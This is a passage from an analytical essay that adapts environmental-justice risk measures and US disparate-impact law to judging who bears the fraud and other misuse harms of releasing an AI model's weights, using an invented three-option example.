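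US regulators have long treated individual risk and population risk as separate problems. If ten people beside a factory each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from it, the expected number of cases is 0.001. If 10 million people in a region each have a 1 in a million chance, the expected number is ten. A regulator would ignore the ten neighbours if it counted only cases, and might ignore the ten cancers if it limited only the highest individual risk.

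EPA's policy on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, considers both the most exposed person and the wider population. *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) adopted a two-step procedure that a court had required in an earlier case about vinyl chloride. The agency first decides what level of risk is acceptable, considering only health. It presumes that the risk is acceptable if the most exposed person would have a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000. This hypothetical person breathes the highest estimated concentration near a plant for 24 hours a day over 70 years. The agency then sets the standard, aiming to bring as many people as possible below about 1 in a million, and at this step it can also consider cost and feasibility.

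The agency had proposed simpler rules, including a limit of one cancer case a year and a limit of 1 in a million on the risk to the most exposed person. It rejected them because each used a single measure of risk and left out information relevant to health. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a benchmark, so the agency can still reject a lower risk if many people are exposed or if several plants stand close together. It also examines how many people fall into each band of risk.

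The agency's decision on plants making ethylbenzene and styrene shows why the bands are useful. The most exposed person had a risk of 2 in 100,000, and the agency expected about one cancer nationwide every 300 years. About 600 people had a risk of around 1 in 100,000, but they accounted for only one expected case every 5,000 years. Almost all of the expected harm fell on roughly 400,000 people with very low individual risks. Further controls would have cost $0.2 million a year and reduced emissions by less than 1%, and the agency did not require them.

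### The most exposed person for a released model

For a released model, the equivalent of the person beside the factory might be an 80-year-old in group C who lives alone, has savings and has already paid a fraudster once. The analogy fails when an attacker has a particular victim in mind. If a man is determined to make sexual deepfakes of a former partner, she is almost certain to be harmed once he has a model that can make them. Every capable image model puts someone in her position, so a limit on the highest individual risk would prohibit them all. Limiting the added risk would help only partly, since he may have an older model that works nearly as well. It seems more workable to set the limit for a small group that the assessor defines in advance, such as the most exposed 1% of adults, and to leave individual cases to the criminal law and the platforms.

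The benzene policy's numbers can't be applied to fraud either. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 is for cancer over a lifetime, whereas option 1 adds a 1 in 500 chance of a serious fraud loss every year for the average member of group C. Nobody has established what level of added fraud risk is acceptable. An assessor can still use the policy's principle that a low total number of cases cannot by itself justify a very high risk for a few people.

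### An average that counts inequality

A table showing the harm to each group conceals less than an average does, but it may not show which option is better overall. The equally distributed equivalent summarises the table in one number that reflects both the amount of harm and its spread. It is the level of harm that, if everyone bore it equally, people would judge as bad as the actual unequal distribution.

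*Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2020) derives the equally distributed equivalent from a thought experiment. Someone will be placed in the population at random, without knowing in advance which person she will be. She can accept the actual distribution of risk or choose a world in which everyone has the same risk. If she particularly dislikes very high risks, she will accept an equal risk somewhat above the average. The equally distributed equivalent is the highest equal risk she would accept.

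Their preferred version for harms is called Kolm–Pollak, after two economists. For groups, the formula is:

Equally distributed equivalent = (1/k) × ln(sum of each group's population share × e^(k × its rate))

Here e is about 2.718, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is a positive number that sets how much inequality counts. (Sheriff and Maguire use a negative parameter, so k is theirs with the sign reversed.)

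Multiplying the baseline rates of 100, 300 and 400 by k = 0.005 gives 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Raising e to those powers gives 1.65, 4.48 and 7.39. Their population-weighted average is 0.7 × 1.65 + 0.25 × 4.48 + 0.05 × 7.39, or about 2.64. Its natural logarithm is 0.972, and dividing by 0.005 gives 194.

| Serious losses per 100,000 a year | No release | Option 1: full weights | Option 2: weaker in other languages | Option 3: hosted access |
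|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 165 | 192 | 192 | 173 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 194 | 255 | 232 | 206 |
| Difference, due to inequality | 29 | 63 | 40 | 33 |

Options 1 and 2 both add 27 to the average, but option 1 adds 61 to the equally distributed equivalent and option 2 adds 38. The last row measures only inequality, and Sheriff and Maguire warn against ranking policies by it. If everyone had the rate of 600 that group C has under option 1, inequality would be zero, but some people would be worse off and no one would be better off.

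Sheriff and Maguire tried the method on an EPA proposal to limit formaldehyde, a gas that can cause cancer and is given off by some of the resins in pressed wood. Congress had acted partly out of concern for people housed in government trailers after Hurricane Katrina. The equally distributed equivalent fell more for people below the poverty line (by 0.073 fatal cancers per million) than for people above it (by 0.055), even though concentrations are highest in new or renovated homes with new furniture, where richer people are more likely to live. Changing the weight on inequality left the main results much the same.

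The measure compares distributions of one harm and assumes that people are otherwise alike, so it does not reflect that a poor person may suffer more from the same loss. The calculation for the fraud example also assumes that everyone in a group faces the same risk. If a tenth of group C had a rate of 4,200, the equally distributed equivalent for option 1 would be far above 255.

### What k expresses and who should choose it

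The parameter k determines how much more an additional loss counts when it falls on a group that already suffers more. If two groups' rates differ by d, an additional loss in the group with the higher rate counts e^(kd) times as much as one in the other. At the baseline, group C's rate is 300 above group A's, so with k at 0.005 an additional loss in group C counts e^1.5 times as much as one in group A, or about 4.5 times. As k approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary average. When k is very high, the result depends almost entirely on the group with the highest rate.

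| k | Weight of an added loss in C, if one in A counts as 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Further cases that would make option 2 as bad as option 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0022 | 1.9 | 216 | 209 | 187 | 7,100 |
| 0.005 | 4.5 | 255 | 232 | 206 | 23,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 339 | 274 | 241 | 66,000 |

Option 1 is worse than option 2 in every row, and would be for any positive k, because the two options have the same total and option 2 shifts harm from group C to groups that remain better off than C. Anyone who dislikes inequality at all will therefore prefer option 2, so people don't need to agree on k.

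The choice of parameter matters when a fairer option causes more harm in total. The last column assumes that the additional frauds raise every group's rate by the same amount. Someone who chose 0.0022 would accept 7,100 more frauds a year to avoid the concentration of harm in group C, while someone who chose 0.01 would accept 66,000. These trade-offs are easier to debate than the parameter's value.

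There is no agreed value for k, so researchers usually calculate results for a range. Sheriff and Maguire derive theirs from an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an additional unit of harm becomes worse when existing harm rises by 1%. The US Census Bureau often uses elasticities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for incomes. Applied to the baseline rates in the fraud example, Sheriff and Maguire's main choice of 0.5 gives the k of 0.0022 in the table. A k of 0.005 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.1, which implies a stronger dislike of inequality than they assumed. The only study they found of people's preferences about an environmental programme produced a mean of 0.72 and a median of 2.8. *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, had already identified the range for this parameter as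 a research priority.

The value of k also depends on the unit. If the assessor expressed losses per million people instead of per 100,000, every rate would be ten times larger, so k would have to be ten times smaller. Keeping k at 0.005 by mistake would greatly exaggerate the weight on group C and could change the order of the options.

The choice of k is a judgment about fairness, so the developer's technical staff have no special authority to make it. The standing panel suggested for choosing the groups could also set k in advance, by answering questions such as how many additional frauds across the country it would accept to spare group C a given number. The panel's members are unlikely to agree on one value, so the assessor could publish the results for their whole range of values.

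A panel might also prefer to protect the worst-off group above all else. *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids* (Pollack, Piansky and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule on a simulated Texas power grid. It modelled which power lines a utility should bury to avoid cutting the supply when the risk of fire was high. Directing 40% of the benefits to areas that scored high on a general vulnerability index failed to reduce outages for Indigenous communities. The worst-off rule instead minimised the percentage of power lost by whichever group lost most, which explicitly limited every group's losses. However, such a rule can leave everyone else much worse off for a tiny improvement in the worst-off group.

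### How the Atkinson index differs

Many studies of pollution have instead used the Atkinson index, which the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced for incomes in 1970. According to Sheriff and Maguire, *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* (Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann, 2006) was the first to use it for pollution. The income formula gives the most weight to people with low values, who are the worst off when the values are incomes but the best off when they are risks.

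The error can reverse a ranking. If an assessor puts the fraud rates into the income formula with a typical setting of 0.5, the equally distributed equivalent is 174 for option 1 and 177 for option 2. Option 1 then appears less harmful, even though it concentrates harm on the group that already suffers most.

Changing the sign of the parameter corrects this, but two differences from Kolm–Pollak remain. The corrected Atkinson index depends on ratios, so it treats mortality risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 as just as unequal as risks of 1 and 0.2. In the fraud example, it would show no change in inequality under option 3, whereas the Kolm–Pollak measure rises from 29 to 33. Ratios are convenient for comparing incomes in different currencies, but losses per 100,000 people need no conversion, and an absolute difference between them represents actual victims.

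The Atkinson approach can also rank two policies one way when an assessor counts deaths and the opposite way when the assessor counts survivors, whereas Kolm–Pollak gives the same order either way. This matters because a risk always lies between 0 and 1, so it can equally be stated as the chance of avoiding the harm. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* adds that risk also differs from income because a government can move money from one person to another but cannot move risk in the same way.

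### Weights in cost-benefit analysis

The US government briefly endorsed another way to account for inequality. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. Ordinary analysis counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. The revision allowed agencies to give more weight to people with low incomes, on the grounds that a dollar matters more to them. The suggested weight was the median income divided by the person's income, raised to the power of 1.4. A $1,000 loss would count as about $2,640 for someone with half the median income and $380 for someone with twice the median. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 version.

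Critics object that weights can justify waste. With these weights, a regulation that cost the richer person $3,000 and gave the poorer one $1,000 would pass a cost-benefit test, because the weighted cost is about $1,140 and the weighted benefit about $2,640. A direct payment of $1,000 would help the poorer person just as much and cost $2,000 less. Many economists conclude that regulators should seek the largest total benefit and leave redistribution to taxes and welfare payments. Other objections are practical: the exponent is open to dispute, small changes in it can reverse a decision, and agencies often don't know the incomes of the people who gain and lose.

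The argument about taxes is weaker for a weight release. It depends on one government being able to tax the people who gain and compensate those who lose, but a published model's beneficiaries and victims may live in different countries. Money also does little to repair the humiliation of a sexual deepfake. Disagreement over the exponent is as much of a problem as disagreement over k, and the data are worse, since complaint records rarely give a victim's income. For fraud, it may be simpler to report how many victims lose more than a certain share of their savings, which addresses some of the same concern without a formula.

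Income weights account for how rich a victim is, whereas the equally distributed equivalent accounts, through k, for how much of the same harm the victim's group already suffers. An assessor who uses both could count the same disadvantage twice, because poor people often suffer more of the harm as well.

### The dispute over California's carbon market

Even when researchers agree on measures, they can disagree about whether a policy widened a gap. California's carbon market, which began in 2013, limits total greenhouse gas emissions from large emitters and lets companies trade permits within that limit. A plant can keep emitting if its owner buys enough permits. Carbon dioxide does not harm the neighbours directly, but burning fuel also releases soot and other local pollutants. Environmental justice groups feared that plants in poor areas would buy permits while plants elsewhere cut their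 emissions.

Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, found a pattern consistent with that fear. After trading began, 52% of regulated facilities increased their average greenhouse gas emissions within the state. The programme's overall reduction came mainly from importing less coal-fired electricity. Of the neighbourhoods where nearby greenhouse gas emissions rose, California classed 47% as disadvantaged, compared with 31% of those where emissions fell.

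Hernandez-Cortes and Meng reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (2020). They found that the pollution gap between disadvantaged areas and others had been widening before 2013, and that the market reversed this, returning the gap to its 2008 level by 2017. A later version estimates that the gaps from the sampled facilities narrowed by 6% to 10% a year.

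| | Cushing and colleagues | Hernandez-Cortes and Meng |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | About 300, including refineries and power plants | Industrial facilities that only the carbon market regulated |
| Comparison | Regulated facilities before and after trading began | Change in trend at regulated facilities compared with unregulated ones |
| Period after trading began | 2013–2015 | 2013–2017 |
| People exposed | Residents within 2.5 miles | Residents wherever a wind model carries the pollution |

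The choice of comparison accounts for part of the disagreement. Suppose a plant emitted 100 tonnes of soot before trading began and 105 afterwards, but would have emitted 110 without the market. Its neighbours breathe more soot than before, but less than they would have without the market. Cushing and colleagues describe what happened near the plants, but they have no control group, so they cannot separate the market's effect from that of a growing economy. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimate the market's effect by assuming that any earlier difference in trends between regulated and unregulated facilities would have continued without it.

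Their results on the gap also became unstable when they replaced the wind model with circles around each plant. The circles that Cushing and colleagues used may therefore have missed where the pollution went.

Cushing and colleagues, however, have the stronger argument about which facilities to include. *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* points out that Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out refineries and power plants, which produced three-quarters of the emissions covered by the market. They excluded these facilities because other rules also affected them and would have obscured the market's effect. Cushing and colleagues reply that carbon markets nearly always operate alongside other rules, and that those rules would have reduced emissions, not raised them. They describe two gas-fired power plants and three refineries where carbon emissions increased. All five also released more of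 at least one major local pollutant, and people of colour made up 58% to 88% of the surrounding population.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng therefore have the stronger evidence about cause, but it covers only a minority of the emissions. Whether the whole market widened or narrowed the gap remains unsettled. The average gap in their study narrowed, but that average conceals a few disadvantaged postal areas in Los Angeles County where the gap widened.

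A similar study of a weight release would be harder still, because everyone can download the file on the same day and no country can serve as a control group. Researchers might compare fraud in languages that the new model writes well with fraud in languages it writes badly. If losses rose only among speakers of the languages it writes well, the model would be a plausible cause. Someone would have to start collecting fraud data by language before the release.

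### When a harm could reach almost everyone

Some misuse, such as starting a pandemic with a model's help, could affect nearly the whole population. In such cases, measures of inequality add little to the decision whether to release the model. If a release raised everyone's yearly risk of death by 100 per 100,000, the Kolm–Pollak equivalent would rise by exactly the same amount, whatever the value of k.

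Averaging over possible outcomes can also mislead. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 5 million deaths has the same expected toll as 5,000 certain deaths. A country can keep functioning after 5,000 deaths, but 5 million at once could cause its hospitals, food supply and government to collapse. For catastrophic harms, assessors should therefore report the probability and the size separately, much as they should report the harm from fraud separately for each group.

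Distribution still matters when judging defences, because some people get protection much later than others. At the end of 2021, a year after the first mass vaccinations against COVID-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had. A developer that counts on rapid vaccination to limit the damage from a misused model should ask who would still be waiting after six months. Recovery would also be uneven after an attack that shut down hospital computers nationwide, since a large chain could bring in specialists and restore its backups while a small clinic might close for good.

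These differences can help to choose between two release plans with similar total risk, and they show where to spend money on protection. They should not distract from reducing the total, which can help the worst-hit group more than spreading the risk evenly would. Suppose that members of group C, who make up 5% of the population, die at three times the average rate. The group then accounts for 750 of the 5,000 expected deaths. Spreading the same risk evenly would reduce its share to 250, while cutting the probability of the pandemic to a tenth would reduce it to 75, even if the group still died at three times the average rate.

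Total risk takes priority only where there is good evidence that a release could contribute to a catastrophe. Most releases will not meet that condition, and a developer that has ruled out the possibility that its model could help cause a pandemic has learned nothing about fraud against group C.

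## Testing for a disproportionate effect

In the fraud example, publishing the full weights has the worst equally distributed equivalent of the three options, but that figure doesn't show whether the developer has a good enough reason to put so much of the harm on group C. Disparate-impact analysis compares the harm with the developer's reasons and alternatives. US regulators applied it to pollution under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The federal government has been withdrawing this use of Title VI since 2025, but a developer can still use the test.

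### The three steps

The Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual*, written before the withdrawal, sets out the test that courts adopted. An investigator first establishes whether a neutral policy has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the organisation responsible can offer a "substantial legitimate justification". Even then, the policy is unlawful if another one would achieve the same aim with less discriminatory effect.

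The manual illustrates this with a school that sends every pupil who is more than five minutes late to the principal's office. The school has referred 100 of its 124 Asian-American pupils (81%) and 100 of its 635 other pupils (16%). Most of the Asian-American pupils live across a motorway and can't walk to school, and the first bus of the morning often arrives after lessons have begun. The school wants to reduce disruption and encourage attendance, which are legitimate aims. But it could change its timetable or excuse pupils whose bus was late. If doing so would serve those aims equally well, the school must do it.

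To complete the first step, the investigator has to identify the policy and show that it caused harm and that the harm is disproportionate. How the policy is defined can decide a case. When New York City sold community gardens in minority neighbourhoods, a court examined the city's provision of open space as a whole and rejected figures that left out nearby regional parks. For a developer, the policy could be one release or a series, and a series may add a lot to group C's losses even if each release adds little. A failure to act can also count as a policy, such as a public body's failure to plan for people who speak little English. By analogy, a developer that tests for fraud only in English has made a choice that may harm speakers of other languages.

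The harm can be physical, economic, social or psychological, and it need not have happened yet. EPA has accepted an increased risk of cancer as sufficient. Counting future harm is essential for model weights, because a developer that waits until people are harmed will already have released the model. But the Department of Justice cautions that it may be too early to examine a policy while an organisation is still choosing between options, which is when a developer needs the answer.

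Benefits to the affected group can offset the harm. When a hospital in Wilmington, Delaware, planned to move from the inner city to a suburb, one appeal judge concluded that better care for minority patients outweighed their longer journeys. An assessor could likewise consider what group C gains from a model fluent in its members' languages. Gains to software companies elsewhere would not reduce the harm to group C, though the developer could cite them in its justification. Even within group C, better translation may benefit different people from those who lose their savings.

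Statistics are not always necessary. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court found it obvious that Chinese-speaking pupils benefited less than others from a school that taught only in English. The same reasoning could apply where no one records fraud losses by language. If a model writes convincingly in a language that banks' filters can't handle, an assessor can predict that speakers of that language will suffer more.

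At the second step, the justification must be important and integral to the organisation's mission, and the policy must demonstrably serve it. The investigator considers the severity of the harm when judging whether the justification is important enough. The third step requires a specific alternative that meets the organisation's objectives, though it may be a different kind of policy or include measures to reduce the harm. The Federal Highway Administration tells recipients that they must consider a feasible alternative with less adverse impact even when their justification is sound.

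### Ratios, differences and significance tests

Investigators usually compare the share of the protected group that suffers harm with the share of everyone else that does. In the school example, the ratio is about 5 and the difference is 65 percentage points, and both suggest a serious problem. For rare harms, the two measures can give very different impressions. Risks of five in a million and one in a million also have a ratio of 5, but differ by only four in a million.

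A significance test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the usual 5% significance level. Under the manual, an agency that relies on statistics must show that a disparity is statistically significant and then decide separately whether it is large enough to matter.

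The second decision is necessary because even tiny effects are statistically significant in large groups. Group A has 70,000 serious fraud losses a year in the baseline, and chance typically moves that total by about 265. A rise of 1 per 100,000 would add 700 cases, which is significant but hardly changes anyone's risk. In the community of 2,000 people described earlier, the test would probably miss a rise of 50%. Before a release, there are no added losses to count, so the assessor can't run the test. The uncertainty then lies in the assumptions behind the estimates, so the assessor has to vary those instead.

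The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule of thumb, a hiring procedure may have an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold.

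The rule does not account for sample size. An employer that hires six of ten men and four of ten women also fails, although chance could easily explain the difference. An employer that hires 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,800 of 10,000 women passes, although chance would rarely produce that gap.

Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that the four-fifths rule came from the context of selection procedures. Selection for a job is a good and fairly common outcome, whereas a serious fraud loss is bad and rare. Under option 1, 99.8% of group C and 99.99% of group A avoid an added loss, so the release would easily pass if an assessor applied the rule to those rates. It would pass even if it harmed one in five members of group C and nobody else, because 80% of group C would remain unharmed.

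Applying the rule to the rate of harm creates the opposite problem. If the assessor flags any group whose rate is more than 25% above the lowest group's, all three options fail. So would a release that added 13 losses per 10 million people in one group and 10 per 10 million in another. The same release can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the assessor counts the people harmed or the people spared.

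The setting also differs, because an employer chooses from a known pool of applicants and can change its own procedure, whereas criminals choose the victims of a released model after the developer has lost control of it. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) reject the 80% rule for a related reason. They argue that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its provider cannot know in advance what a fair outcome would be in each. They count companies that publish weights as providers, and recommend that providers study how their design choices affect fairness and that they disclose whom they supply.

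They are mainly concerned with biased results, such as medical models that work less well for some patients, rather than deliberate misuse. Disclosure is also harder for a developer that publishes weights, since anyone can pass on a copy. But an assessor doesn't need a universal definition of a fair outcome to see that one release plan would harm group C more than another plan would.

### The test applied to the fraud example

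Several measures of disparity are possible for the three options.

| Added serious losses per 100,000 people a year | Option 1: full weights | Option 2: weaker in other languages | Option 3: hosted access |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group C | 200 | 56 | 20 |
| Group A | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Ratio of C to A | 20 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Difference between C and A | 190 | 40 | 15 |
| Everyone outside group C | 18 | 25 | 8 |
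| Ratio of C to everyone outside it | 11 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Every group is worse off under option 2 than under option 3. In group C, option 2 adds 56 losses per 100,000 people, compared with 20 under option 3. Option 2 is still fairer by either ratio, because it also does more harm to group A, which lowers the ratio. An assessor who chose by ratio would therefore choose the wrong option.

The difference between the groups gives the right order here, but it can mislead in the same way. If hosted access added 20 losses per 100,000 in group A instead of 5, the difference between A and C would disappear and the ratio would fall to 1. Group C would be no better off, and group A would have 10,500 more victims a year. Ratios and differences can show that a release affects a group disproportionately, but to choose between options, the assessor should compare the harm each group would suffer under each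 option.

The ratio also depends on the comparison group. A Title VI analysis usually compares group C with everyone outside it, which lowers the ratio for option 1 from 20 to 11. Merging groups can conceal even more. If the assessor combined groups B and C, option 1 would add 67 losses per 100,000 people to the merged group, hiding the 200 in group C. The Department of Justice advises against combining groups in different situations for this reason.

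Option 1 clearly meets the first step if the estimates are sound. They count only losses that would not occur without the release, so they already account for causation, even though criminals commit the fraud. Environmental cases provide a precedent for this indirect responsibility, since the body under investigation is often a state agency that issued a permit to the private plant causing the pollution.

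At the second step, the developer might argue that publishing the weights lets hospitals and researchers use the model without sending data to anyone. That is a legitimate aim, and publication serves it. Wanting to attract attention before a competitor does would be a much weaker reason for adding 10,000 serious losses a year in a group of 5 million.

The result of the third step depends on how the developer describes its aim. If the aim is to give people a good translation tool, hosted access may achieve it with a tenth of the added harm to group C. If the aim is to let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, hosted access cannot achieve it. A developer could rule out every alternative by making publication itself the aim, so someone other than the developer should approve the wording of the aim before the comparison begins.

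### Moving harm from one group to another

If option 3 cannot meet the aim, the choice is between options 1 and 2, each of which adds 27,000 cases. Moving from option 1 to option 2 spares 7,200 people in group C but adds 4,200 victims in group A and 3,000 in group B.

This is arguably an improvement because group C starts with the highest rate of fraud and has the weakest defences. Option 2 also removes 144 losses per 100,000 people in group C, while adding 6 per 100,000 in group A and 12 per 100,000 in group B. Most people would accept a very small increase in their own risk to spare someone else a much larger one, and option 2's lower equally distributed equivalent reflects that preference. In Title VI terms, option 2 achieves the aim with less discriminatory effect, provided the weaker model still does what the developer needs.

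However, option 2 prevents no fraud overall. A pensioner in group B who loses her savings is no better off because someone in group C kept theirs, and she has not agreed to the exchange. The developer would have to alter the model in a way it expects to harm more people in groups A and B, which some people consider worse than failing to prevent harm to group C. Group C would also lose some of the benefit of a model that works well in its members' languages.

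The case for option 2 is also weaker when we consider whether victims can recover their losses. In the invented figures used earlier for scoring, 20% of fraud victims in group A, 80% in group B and 50% in group C cannot earn the money back. If the same percentages apply to the added cases, option 1 leaves 14,400 more people with a permanent loss and option 2 leaves 14,040. The total hardly changes, but the number in group B rises from 8,000 to 10,400.

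US law reflects a similar tension. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had acted unlawfully when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The city had feared a disparate-impact claim, but the court required strong evidence that the city would have lost one. Option 2 doesn't sort individuals by race, so the legal question is different, but people in groups A and B could make the same moral complaint.

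A developer that chooses option 2 should still report that the option adds 7,200 victims in groups A and B and spares 7,200 people in group C, because readers can't tell this from the phrase "less discriminatory".

### When meeting a standard counts as proof of safety

Under Title VI, EPA could investigate state agencies that received its money. Its best-known decision concerned Select Steel, which planned a steel-recycling mill near Flint, Michigan. Residents complained in 1998 that the state's permit would harm Black people living nearby. EPA dismissed the complaint that October. Because the area met the national air standards for lead and ozone, which the agency had set to protect health with a margin of safety, EPA concluded that there was no adverse effect. It therefore did not need to examine whether any effect was disproportionate.

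The decision has a practical defence, since companies and states need to know what they must do to get a permit. But an area can meet the standard for each pollutant and still have a high cumulative impact. A standard may also turn out to be too weak. EPA made its lead limit ten times stricter in 2008, so meeting the 1998 limit was poor evidence of safety. In a 2013 draft policy, the agency proposed to stop presuming that an area suffers no adverse effect if it meets a health standard.

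A federal judge in New Jersey rejected similar reasoning in April 2001. The state had approved a cement-processing plant in Camden after checking that it would meet air standards. The judge found that the plant would still harm its neighbours' health and blocked it with a preliminary injunction.

A release assessment could repeat the Select Steel error by treating a model below the threshold for catastrophic risk as harmless to everyone, including group C. A limit on average harm would have the same weakness. If a government allowed up to 200 serious losses per 100,000 adults, option 1 would comply because its average is 192, even though group C's rate would be 600.

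### Who can enforce the test

Five days after the Camden ruling, the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI regulations on disparate impact. Martha Sandoval had challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving-licence exam only in English. An appeals court reversed the Camden ruling that December. People could still sue over intentional discrimination, but for disparate impact they had to ask the funding agency to act.

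EPA was often slow to act or did not act at all. Deloitte, a consulting firm hired to review the agency's civil rights office, reported in 2011 that EPA had decided within its 20-day deadline whether to accept a complaint in only 6% of 247 cases. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, examined 265 complaints from 1996 to 2013 and found that EPA had rejected or dismissed more than nine in ten. Some complaints were filed too late or fell outside the agency's authority, so the dismissal rate alone doesn't prove that EPA ignored valid cases. But the US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2016 that the agency had never made a formal finding of discrimination or withheld money because of one.

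A California pesticide case shows the harm that delay can do. In 1999, parents complained about a pesticide that farmers used near schools with many Latino pupils. The EPA compared those pupils with all children in the state's public schools, but didn't reach a preliminary finding of disparate impact until 2011, when nearly all the pupils from 1999 had left school.

Other departments did not do much more. The Department of Justice (2025) described its own enforcement of the disparate-impact rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds for the financial years 2020 to 2024, while it made about 21,600 awards over four years. One possible reason is that an agency's main sanction is to stop the money, which may hurt the people who depend on the programme.

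Similar failures could occur with model releases. If the developer alone decides whether to assess a group and whether its own reasons are good enough, fraud victims in group C will have even less power than residents who complained to EPA, and may not know that an assessment exists. Delay would also be worse, because the developer can't recall the weights after a late finding. An assessor whose only possible response is to refuse a release altogether may hesitate to find any disproportionate effect.

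### The Louisiana investigations

EPA used its powers more actively under President Biden. In April 2022 it opened investigations into Louisiana's environmental and health agencies over pollution along the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, an industrial area known as Cancer Alley. That October it sent the state a letter of initial findings, citing evidence that Black residents near some plants faced disproportionate health risks. One concern was chloroprene, a likely carcinogen that a synthetic-rubber plant released close to a primary school.

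Louisiana sued in May 2023, arguing that Title VI did not allow EPA to regulate disparate impact. EPA closed the investigations the next month without a final finding or an agreement with the state. Bogardus (2026), in *EPA to trim environmental justice rules*, attributes the closure to opposition from Republican officials in Louisiana and elsewhere. The lawsuit continued, and in August 2024 a federal judge permanently barred EPA and the Justice Department from enforcing Title VI disparate-impact requirements in Louisiana.

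The residents had gained an official account of the risks but no binding decision about them. An assessment of a model could end the same way if a developer, an investor or a government dislikes the early results. The assessor can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to publish the estimates for each group even if the project stops. A government that wants to require these assessments also needs clear legislative authority, or a court may strike down the whole requirement after one dispute.

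### The withdrawal of the federal rules

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and the attorney general to begin repealing the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. The Department of Justice repealed its own rules on 10 December 2025, with immediate effect and no public comment period. Before that repeal, 26 federal agencies had such rules.

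Other departments followed in 2026. The Commerce Department adopted the same reasoning in a rule that took effect on 16 April (Federal Register, 2026). The Department of the Interior changed its rules on 22 May, the Department of Transportation on 11 June and the Department of Labor on 2 July. The Transportation rule removed the word "effect" from a ban on discrimination in choosing sites for facilities, which many environmental disputes are about. The Department of Education published its final rule on 24 July, and the health department published its own the same day, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

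Bogardus reported that EPA sent its own repeal to the White House for review on 11 August. No final rule was publicly known by early December, so the text it would repeal may still be in force outside Louisiana. Even so, that text offers communities little protection while the president's order discourages enforcement.

The four-fifths rule is also in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of employment law are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission currently applies them, and it specifically criticised the guidelines that contain the rule. According to National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 on withdrawing the guidelines, with effect from January 2027. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that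 former leaders of the commission replied that the opinion is legally flawed and could mislead employers. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and it does not repeal the employment statute, in which Congress expressly included the disparate-impact test.

### The arguments over the repeal

The government's main legal argument is that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so agencies had no authority to prohibit anything more. The Department of Justice relies on *Sandoval*, in which the Supreme Court saw "considerable tension" between the agencies' regulations and its earlier decisions, but assumed without deciding that the regulations were valid. The department also cites a 2024 ruling that ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

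The department argues on constitutional grounds that the rules encourage the discrimination they are supposed to prevent. An organisation that can be liable for an unintended racial disparity has a reason to monitor race and adjust its decisions until the disparity disappears. The department considers this racial balancing, which the Constitution generally forbids. It also argues that the usual racial categories are arbitrary and that the rules cause confusion and expense.

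Critics reply that a ban on intentional discrimination misses much of the problem. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says that a neutral, well-intentioned policy can still prolong the effects of past discrimination. A state that approves plants only on cheap industrial land may have no racial motive, but that land may be beside Black neighbourhoods because earlier governments put industry there. The programme also stresses that the standard never prohibited every disproportionate effect. A complainant generally needed extensive statistical evidence that a particular policy had caused significant harm and, if the policy's aims were legitimate, also had to show that there was a less discriminatory alternative.

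When it announced its repeal, the Department of Education claimed that "demographic data alone" could establish a violation. That does not fit a test that also considers reasons and alternatives. But the Justice Department acknowledged in its old manual that agencies sometimes moved to preliminary findings right after the first step. A school facing such a finding might have changed its policy to avoid the dispute, even if it had a good defence.

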